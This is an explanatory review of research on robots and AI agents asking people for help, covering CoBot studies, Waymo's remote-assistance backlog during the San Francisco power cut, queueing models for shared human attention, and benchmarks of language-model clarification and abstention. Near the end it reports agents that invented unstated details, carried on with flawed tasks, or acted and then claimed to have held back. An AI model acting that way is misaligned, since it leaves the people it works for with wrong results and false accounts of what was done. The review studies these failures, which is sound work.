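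A person can also understand the question and still give an answer that only another person could follow. Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied this in *I Can't Help Myself!* using a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels with a video link. An operator drove it around two university buildings and asked strangers the way to places such as lifts, lounges and water fountains, all within 20 metres. In half the sessions, the screen showed the operator's face. In the others, the operator's voice sounded robotic and the screen showed a sound wave, so the robot seemed autonomous. People were far more willing to help when they could see a face, but their directions did not detectably differ between the two conditions.

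People gestured in all but two of the 68 sets of directions analysed, and in 47 the words were ambiguous without the gesture. One person's spoken directions were just "Yeah, that way". Another told the robot to go past "the tables", but there were several groups of tables, and only the person's pointing showed which ones. Just three sets included a distance or an angle, such as a turn of 130 degrees.

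A robot that could only transcribe speech would therefore have received incomplete directions 69% of the time from people who were trying to help. It is harder to say how often the robot would have got lost, because the operator could see people pointing and the researchers didn't check whether the directions were correct.

Sometimes it was unclear whether the robot had received an answer. Some people said "I don't know", which could be true or a polite refusal. Once, the robot approached two people. One hid from it, and the other started talking to a passer-by. The one who had hidden then came back and joined that conversation, while the other began to answer the robot. Software that expects one reply from one person would probably have stopped waiting for an answer by then.

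Liang and colleagues suggest that robots should interpret landmarks and gestures together. A simpler remedy is to limit how people can answer, as the CoBots did when they showed the two lifts on a touch screen. The robot then doesn't have to work out which tables somebody meant, but this is less natural than talking and pointing, and it works only if the designers know the possible answers in advance.

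### The answer is wrong

If a passenger tells CoBot-2 that it has reached its floor when it hasn't, the robot finds out only after leaving the lift. It then has to ask for help with the whole lift ride again, so one careless answer can lead to five more requests.

The check comes too late. The team meant the camera's reading of the floor number to replace the passenger's answer, but using both would be safer. If the two disagreed, the robot could ask again while still in the lift.

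#### Wrong answers from experts

The long CoBot record includes errors by people who knew the robots well. At the start of a run, an operator told the robot where it was. More than 93% of the 3,199 runs needed no later correction to the robot's position, and the other 196 needed one to three. Biswas and Veloso report that over 80% of the corrections came within the first 0.5 km of a run, largely because the operator had entered an inaccurate starting position.

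The distance figure is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears. The average run covered about 310 metres, so the robots did most of their driving in the first 0.5 km of a run. If run lengths were exponentially distributed, about 80% of all driving would fall within that distance (1 − e^(−0.5/0.31) ≈ 0.80). Corrections unrelated to the starting position would then be just as concentrated there.

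Biswas and Veloso may still be right, since they ran the robots and knew how their operators started them. But the software also made a difference. After the team switched to a new localisation program in February 2014, the robots travelled significantly farther between corrections. The new program may have lost the robot's position less often, or it may have worked better from a poor starting position.

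The operators' corrections did not always work either. In 26 cases a second correction followed the first, more than three-quarters of the time within the next 0.5 km of travel. Biswas and Veloso believe that even operators often found it hard to enter the robot's position correctly. The overall rates give this some support, since about 6% of runs needed a correction, but up to 13% of corrected runs needed another, even though part of the run was already over. A confusing stretch of corridor could also cause repeated corrections, so operator error may not explain all of them.

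Even an expert operator who knows exactly which corridor a robot is in can give it the wrong position. The robot needs to know the direction it is facing as well as its point on the map, and the operator can place it a little too far along the corridor or at the wrong angle. It might help if the robot compared the operator's answer with its laser scan before setting off, and asked again if the walls didn't line up.

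### People say they have helped when they have not

The office workers in the three-day CoBot study had an easier question to answer. The robot came to their offices and asked where it was, so they were almost certain to know. *Is Someone in this Office Available to Help Me?* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2012) found that everyone who told the robot its location was correct.

The physical tasks went less well. Some people told the robot that they had moved chairs when they had not. When the robot asked for a written note, two people left a blank one and two left an incomplete one. One person blamed frustration at being asked again. These are *false confirmations*, in which someone says they did what the robot asked but has done only part of it or none of it.

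The difference in effort probably explains much of this. Giving a robot the right room number takes no longer than giving it the wrong one, so people have little reason to lie. But moving chairs takes much longer than claiming to have moved them, so a false confirmation is the quickest way for a busy person to get rid of the robot without being rude.

A robot can also catch a false answer about its location more easily than it can catch a useless note. It already has an estimate of where it is, and its sensors keep collecting evidence as it drives. If someone says it is beside the kitchen and the walls don't match, it can ask somebody else. A robot that can't read handwriting can't check a note this way, so it has only the person's word that the note says anything useful.

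Even when a robot can't see a person's action, designers can sometimes give it a way to check the result. CoBot-2 detected obstacles with a laser and a depth camera, so it could look for a clear path after someone said they had moved a chair. Similarly, the STRANDS software counted a recovery as successful only if the robot then kept moving. For deliveries, a scale under the basket would show whether anyone had taken the printout. CoBot-2 instead relied on people pressing "Done", including at the start of a delivery, when pressing it too early could send the robot off with an empty basket.

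False confirmations do more damage if the robot learns whom to ask. Under the 2011 model, a robot raises its estimate of a person's availability each time that person answers, so it would keep returning to someone who always says "done" at once. If people give false confirmations because they are tired of being asked, these repeat visits will lead to more of them. An honest refusal would be better for both the person and the robot, because the robot could go straight to the next office. A robot should therefore make it as easy to say "not now" as to say "done".

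### People help when they should refuse

If a robot has no right to make a request, a person's compliance should not count as a success, as it has so far. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would comply with such a request at two Harvard dormitories whose doors open only with an electronic card. A hidden operator made a small wheeled robot by the door ask people to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

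In some trials the robot was unmarked. In others it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. For comparison, the researchers also had the unmarked robot ask to be let out.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Unmarked robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
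| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own were about four times as likely to let the robot in when it carried a box of cookies. Several people who met the unmarked robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who saw it with the cookies thought they knew. A clear purpose helps a legitimate robot get help, but the dormitory results show that it works just as well when the purpose is false.

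Groups let the unmarked robot in far more often than people alone did, the opposite of what the bystander effect predicts. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence and kept their doubts to themselves. Curiosity may also have contributed, because groups often laughed and talked about how cool the robot was. One woman said she had let it in only to share the video on Snapchat.

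Booth and colleagues expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in. The difference was not statistically significant, and they conclude that people who were alone were equally likely to do either. With only 10 and 16 trials, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The most alarming result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb. They helped in only 29 of the other 57 trials, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. The count also includes remarks from interviews afterwards, so some people may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about their concerns. But at least some of them apparently suspected danger and still opened the door.

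According to Harvard's engineering school, only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter. This was probably the group member who asked whether it had "swipe", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in. Another participant ran to fetch the security guard. The guard knew about the experiment and let them both in, but the researchers counted this as a refusal.

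People are also careless about doors when no robot is involved. Booth and colleagues cite a test at US airports where undercover agents followed staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may have let the robot in only because they are used to holding doors open. The study covers students at one university, most of whom had probably never met an unaccompanied robot. They might become more careful after a single theft.

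Solving this problem requires proof beyond the robot's own explanation, which a dishonest operator can copy. Booth and colleagues call for systems that let people check the credentials of a robot and anyone controlling it. A building could also give approved robots electronic access, as it does for residents, and tell people never to open the door for any other robot. Approved robots would no longer have to ask people to let them in, and an honest robot at the wrong door would also be kept out.

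### Apologies and other remedies

After a request or task goes wrong, the robot still has to deal with the person it let down. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues asked 317 people online to judge a short illustrated story. Chris, who has a knee injury, asks a robot for a Coke and gets a Sprite. When Chris points out the mistake, the robot either just says "OK" or tries one of three remedies: apologising, offering the Sprite for free, or offering to try again and suggesting that Chris could show it a picture of a Coke. In a control version, the robot brings the right drink.

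The participants rated the robot and predicted how Chris would feel, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Right drink | Wrong drink, no remedy | Apology | Free drink | Offer to try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris's satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| Chris's willingness to use the robot again | 4.61 | 2.66 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 3.12 |
| The robot's competence | 4.01 | 2.99 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
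| Trust in the robot | 3.81 | 2.84 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

All three remedies made the robot seem more polite, and each improved at least one rating of the service. But the improvements were small compared with the damage. The free drink raised satisfaction the most, but it restored only about a fifth of the satisfaction lost through the mistake. None of the remedies significantly increased trust.

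A warning beforehand did somewhat better on that point. In half of the stories with a mistake, the robot said at the start that it might have trouble telling Coke from other drinks. This raised trust from 2.73 to 3.01, although participants thought Chris would be no more willing to use the robot again. If the robot knew that it might confuse the cans, it could also have asked Chris before leaving what a Coke looked like.

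The best remedy depended on the person. Participants who said they liked having a good relationship with waiters responded best to the apology and rated the free drink hardly better than no remedy. Those who cared more about efficiency preferred the free drink and tended to dislike the offer to try again, perhaps because it meant more work for Chris. That offer is partly a help request, since the robot asks Chris for a picture. Some people may therefore be less willing to help a robot fix a mistake it has just made.

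Lee and colleagues caution that their study covered only one task and one error, and that people may react differently to a real robot. Someone who is actually thirsty and has a bad knee might also be less forgiving than someone reading about a person who is. The robot did not correct its mistake in any version of the story, so the experiment can't show how much better people would have felt if it had come back with a Coke.

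These remedies also work only if the robot learns that something has gone wrong. Chris told the robot about the Sprite, but CoBot-2 had recorded a failed delivery as complete, so it had no reason to apologise.

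## One person helping many robots or agents

CoBot-2's rule of emailing its research group after a five-minute wait suits a single robot, because the researchers rarely get an email and one of them can go and look. In a building with 40 such robots, a lift breakdown could trigger 40 emails to the same few people within minutes. Most of the robots would then wait a long time, even though each had followed its rule correctly.

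When robots share a helper, each request takes the helper's time, makes the robot that asked wait, and delays the others. Staffing for the average number of requests also fails when something makes many robots ask at once. As an invented example, suppose that 70 people help 3,000 vehicles, and each vehicle needs someone's attention 1% of the time. If the vehicles get into trouble independently, about 30 need help at any moment and rarely more than 45, so 70 helpers are plenty. But if a power cut makes 800 of the vehicles need attention 10% of the time, the whole fleet creates enough work for 102 people, and the queue grows until the power returns.

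### Dividing an operator's attention

Robotics researchers usually treat sharing an operator among robots as a scheduling problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reviews several examples. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) modelled an operator who assists partly autonomous robots as a *restless bandit*, a problem in which someone can attend to only some of many processes while the others keep changing. They worked out when the operator can rely on a score called a Whittle index and help whichever robot has the highest. The score is roughly the highest fee at which the operator's attention to that robot would still be worthwhile. Software can compute each robot's score from that robot's situation alone, so adding a robot to the fleet doesn't change the other scores.

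Costen and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for help from an operator whose skill the system didn't know in advance. Their method weighs the immediate benefit of help against what the system would learn about the operator. Similarly, Nanavati's planner sometimes asked people for help to find out how helpful they were.

### Remote helpers for driverless vehicles

The largest fleets that share human helpers are now fleets of driverless vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop them how they use remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their helpers step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

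Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in six US cities, gave figures that allow a rough ratio of vehicles to helpers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per helper, but no helper watches a fixed group of vehicles. A car sends a request to a shared pool, and the system assigns the request to a free helper with the right training. The helper gives advice, which the car can reject, and usually returns to the pool within seconds.

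Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. It also compares Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. That is far too little for people to be driving the cars remotely, but enough for them to answer several short requests on every ride.

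The companies also differ in their plans for when helpers are busy. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its helpers are. If they have too much to do, it can call in more staff, pass requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Withdrawing cars is useful in an emergency because it is faster than training people.

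Improving the vehicles can remove some requests for help. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how much less help the cars needed overall.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

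Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published soon after the outage, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers.

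A filing to the state regulator by Waymo (2026) gives most of the times below. The 2:30 complaint comes from LightSource.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights go out, but Waymo sees no notable problems for several hours |
| About 2:30 pm | Someone makes the first complaint to the city about a stalled Waymo |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
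| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |

If this account is right, it is a clear case of correlated requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. It is sensible for any one car to request confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but many of these cars had reason to do so at the same time.

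The cars also seem to have been unable to drop the kind of request that surged, even when the way was clear. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a helper answers. But according to the regulatory filing, cars that asked for confirmation at a dark junction waited until a helper dealt with the request.

#### How many cars got stuck

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both reported these stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. But only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so each made about two such stops on average.

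Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark junction, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no two-minute wait. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

Most of the cars therefore coped, but those that didn't caused serious problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times.

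#### Was the queue to blame?

Industry sources gave LightSource a competing explanation, that the power cut might have disrupted the mobile network and kept the cars from reaching their helpers. LightSource took a Waymo spokesperson's comment as apparent support, but the spokesperson had said only that some cars sought more context.

The changes Waymo made suggest that it saw the number of requests as the problem. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole area as having no power so that cars there ask less often. Neither would do much to help a car that had lost its connection. But Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, how many helpers were on duty or how long answers took, so outsiders can't rule out a network problem as well.

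Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline fits this view, since Waymo didn't suspend its service until almost an hour after the surge began. An alert would have helped the company stop sending cars into the area sooner.

Marking the area also addresses the cause of the requests more directly than hiring helpers would. The cars all requested help because of the same power cut, so one person who knows about it can give the whole fleet useful information. If the system treats each request separately, helpers have to supply that information repeatedly.

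Answering requests in the wrong order can also waste helpers' time. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might mean freeing particular cars first. Telling a blocked car to go achieves nothing until the car in front has moved. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, but it declined to give its ratio of helpers to cars.

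### A model of several agents sharing one person

Wang and colleagues study a similar problem with software agents. In their running example, a manager has asked several agents to arrange a purchase each, and each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The fact may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

The model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of independent work, such as comparing prices, that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also submit a question and carry on while the question is pending. The manager is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. A central program makes the choices for all the agents and tries to keep the total of four costs low:

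- *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- *κ* for each question submitted, because it interrupts the manager
- *η* for each answer, because it takes the manager's time

Since submitting and answering have separate costs, an unanswered question isn't free, as it was in the 2011 CoBot model.

#### When to stop searching

An agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and *α* the probability that one search finds the fact if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

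*q*(*k*) = *p* × *α* × (1 − *α*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *α*)^*k*]

The top line is the probability that the fact is in the records, that *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom line is the probability of *k* failures, either because the fact isn't there or because the searches missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chances fall quickly:

| Failed searches | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
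|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Suppose the agent has finished its other work and has already asked, but the manager is away. It should search again if

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which is the manager's time plus an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, a success saves 3, so searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 1 in 30. The agent should give up after five failures.

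The higher the cost of interrupting the manager, *κ*, the longer the agent should search before first asking for help. With these numbers, it should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if *κ* is 3, and after three if *κ* is 8.

#### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

It might seem that an agent with other work to do can put off asking. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In one of their examples, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and a single search settles the matter. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, a question and an answer cost 1 each. The manager is available half the time. The expected total costs are:

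| Agent | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching first, since it would otherwise sit idle. If it has work to do, searching takes up a period it could have spent working, whereas it can keep working while the manager replies.

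Asking at once is the better choice here only because the agent can withdraw its question if it finds the fact first. If the agent had to stop searching when it asked, asking at once would cost 4.00, and it should search first. An agent that can withdraw questions can therefore ask earlier, but this can mean more work for the manager, who answers 75% of the time in this example if the agent asks at once and 50% if it searches first.

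The advantage of asking at once is also small. It disappears if the cost of interrupting the manager is 1.1 instead of 1, a difference no company could measure reliably. More generally, an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily well designed. In the paper's wider tests with repeated searches, adding a unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of settings. The option to withdraw questions lowered the total cost in every setting, even though the person answered more questions in 19% to 40% of them.

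#### Why agents can't be ranked one at a time

Once several questions are waiting, the program must decide which one the manager should answer. A simple method would give each question a score based on its own urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order, using three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
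|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

In this example, the manager is always available, and one search shows whether a fact is in the records. If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, which gives an expected cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135. If C is also waiting, the manager should answer B first, which gives 7.360 compared with 7.650. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score computed from each task alone can rank them correctly in both.

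A's agent will probably find its fact without help, but with only two tasks, leaving it to search isn't worth the risk, because A is urgent and delaying B by one period does little harm. When C joins the queue, answering A first leaves both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only C will still need an answer.

Wang and colleagues accept that approximate scores can still work well, especially if the scores change with demand for the person's attention. The wrong order is less than 1% worse than the right one in the two-task case and about 4% worse in the three-task case.

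#### Pricing the person's attention

Finding the best plan for a whole group takes too much computation if the group is large. Wang and colleagues' method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, uses smaller problems that a computer can solve exactly. It first works out the lowest expected cost of each task if its agent had the manager to itself. Then it does the same for every pair of tasks sharing the manager, and subtracts the two separate costs. The remainder is the price of sharing:

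*estimated total* = *sum of the separate costs* + *sum of the prices of sharing for all pairs*

For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds an average penalty of 2. In each period, the program picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties.

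The researchers tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the best possible result:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without prices for sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
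| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are measured against three crude rules. Most of that gain comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task, since the version that ignores shared attention gets within 1.24% of the optimum. Coordination matters more in larger groups. Accounting for shared attention saved 12.1% on average with 48 tasks, compared with 2.3% with four tasks in the same tests.

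Wang and colleagues also had a language model carry out procurement tasks in groups of four. A script played the manager and always gave the right answer. When searches were expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the version without prices for sharing, though the saving varied greatly among the ten groups tested (standard deviation 27.2%). When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies cost exactly the same.

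#### Wrong answers and wrong probabilities

Real helpers make mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case to dispute self-driving car companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

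Even occasional wrong answers can change what an agent should do. In the earlier example of an agent with one unit of other work, suppose one answer in ten is wrong and each wrong answer takes the equivalent of two periods to correct. This adds an average of 0.2 periods per answer, which is enough to remove the advantage of asking at once. Errors that nobody notices would do more harm, and helpers may make more of them when the queue is long. Wang and colleagues also assume that the records an agent consults are correct, although real records could be out of date.

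The researchers tested the program with wrong probabilities. They set *p* to half or 1.5 times its true value, reduced *α* by a quarter, or raised or lowered its estimate of the manager's availability by 0.2. The average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst case rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. When the program underestimated availability, the simpler policy that ignored sharing did better than the pairwise one. A company that can't estimate well when its staff are free might therefore gain little from the pairwise policy.

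These tests don't cover a power cut, because the model assumes that each agent's chance of finding its fact is independent of the others'. The model also requires a separate answer to every question. In San Francisco, the cars needed much the same information, so a helper might have done best to give it to all of them at once. A program that first grouped similar questions could save more time than one that put them in the ideal order.

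### People who supervise several software agents

A growing number of people manage several agents at once, though most users of coding agents still run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's usage data on Codex, its coding agent. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's workers ran a single workflow at a time, and 28.6% regularly oversaw five or more agents. In another article on the same data, Vaughan (2026) reports that 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users did not run agents concurrently in the week ending 11 June 2026.

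OpenAI's staff are unusually skilled with these tools, and their habits may show what heavy use will look like elsewhere. But the figures cover only the number of agents running, not how often those agents ask questions. Five agents that each work for hours without a question may need less attention than one that stops to ask every few minutes.

Other evidence suggests that the questions do compete. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study by Wilmers and colleagues (2026), which describes employees managing competing requests from agents and building tools to sort them. Like Waymo after the power cut, these employees needed a way to decide which requests to handle first. Some heavy users also told Axios, in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), that supervising several fast-moving agents left them mentally exhausted. A model that treats every answer as equally demanding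 leaves out this fatigue, because the twentieth answer of the afternoon is probably more tiring than the first.

A company can also reduce the queue by changing when its agents ask for help. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company. When few staff are available, it can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to them. This prevents a backlog, but a customer with a difficult problem may be less likely to reach a person on a busy day.

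#### Approving without reading

A person who receives many similar requests may start approving them without reading them. The usage figures don't measure how carefully people read, and the Wang model is based on the assumption that people answer correctly, so neither can be used to detect this.

Ordinary performance measures could also miss a helper who approves requests without reading them. Waymo assesses helpers on correctness and handling time. If 99 of every 100 requests deserve a "yes", a helper who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and faster than a careful colleague. Waymo withdraws a helper's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives helpers a reason to be careful, but only if somebody finds the mistake.

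To detect habitual approval, a company could mix in recorded requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many the helpers approve. It could also look for types of request that people almost always approve. Where a wrong approval would do little harm, the agent could stop asking, which would leave people more time for other requests. If a wrong approval could send a car past a school bus, the agent should show the helper what might be wrong, for example with a picture of the bus's stop sign.

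## When language-model agents ask, defer and escalate

A language-model agent is a program that reads an instruction and acts on it through tools such as email, a database or a payment system. Suppose an office manager tells one to pay the invoice from a printing firm. Any of these problems could come up:

- The firm has sent two unpaid invoices. The agent asks which one the manager means, then pays it. Asking for missing information and then continuing is *clarification*.
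- The invoice includes a late fee that the office may not owe. The agent has all the facts, but the manager should choose whether to pay or object, so the agent leaves that decision to her. This is *deferral*.
- The firm's bank details have changed since last month, which could mean fraud. The manager can't check this any better than the agent can, so the agent passes the problem to the finance department. This is *escalation*.

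An agent that asks a clarifying question may need only a one-word reply. An agent that defers a decision has to explain the options, and one that escalates a problem has to reach somebody other than the person who set the task. Researchers often use one word for two or all three of these acts.

A software agent that lacks a detail can invent one and carry on, and the result looks like finished work, whereas a robot that can't press a lift button stops in the lobby, where somebody may see it. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a case in which a user asks for a program to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about other things and took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama-70B wrote code that would probably run without an error message, but it sorted the list by ID in ascending order, and the user had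 mentioned neither.

An agent can also state its assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into asking, assuming openly and showing no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption works well in a written report, because the reader can correct it, but badly for a payment, which may be hard to get back.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

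An agent that doesn't ask for help may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each one was ambiguous.

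When judging whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably often, commonly 60% to 80% of the time. When answering the questions, none of the models asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers had also told the models to answer, which discourages them from asking questions. All ten models are now old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

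Agents that look things up before they act may be less likely to ask for help. When Su and Cardie gave models relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages seem to have acted as a sign that the question had an answer, although they didn't show which Annie the user meant.

#### Asking again after an answer

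A model that asks questions must also decide when to stop. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues, built from 1,020 ambiguous requests. Each request was continued in six ways, with a simulated user who was precise, vague, off-topic, self-contradictory, factually wrong or unwilling to say more. At each turn, a model had to choose between asking and answering. After a precise reply or a refusal, the right choice was generally to answer, and after the other four it was to ask again.

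The table shows how often some of the models chose correctly after the user's first reply. The last row is the average for all ten models tested.

| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 73% |
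| Average of ten | 66% | 77% | 79% | 44% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little, but many of them asked too much when the user had just given a precise answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question in 63% of these cases. Only the smallest Qwen model clearly answered too soon.

The researchers also report that accuracy falls sharply as a dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for instance, falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. The drop seems to result largely from how they scored the dialogues. For each of the ten models, second-turn accuracy is within a percentage point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by accuracy after the user's reply (for GPT-4.1, 0.777 × 0.721 = 0.56). A dialogue therefore appears to count as correct only if every choice so far was correct, and such a score falls as the dialogue gets longer even if the model gets no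 worse.

### Acting when the agent should stop

An agent with tools can cancel somebody's flight by mistake, which does more harm than a wrong answer about a film. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models held back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair are almost identical, but one contains a single reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, contradictory records or a broken tool.

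An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and stops at the flawed one, by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random could score at most 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models got 45.7% of pairs right, passing 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

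Being good at one kind of task didn't make a model good at the other. Multiplying the two averages gives 48%, close to the actual paired score, as one would expect if the skills were unrelated. The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. A company worried about wrong payments would prefer Claude's results, although it would have to accept more needless stops.

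The models' results depended heavily on the kind of problem, averaging 67% when they lacked a suitable tool but 28% when their sources contradicted each other. A missing tool blocks an agent much as a closed door blocks a robot, whereas an agent with contradictory records can pick one and continue. The models were about as cautious when a task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as when it only called for a report. They refused or asked in 63% of flawed tasks of the first kind and 62% of the second.

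Runs on the flawed tasks ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Carried on as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Held back but did not explain that there was a problem | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

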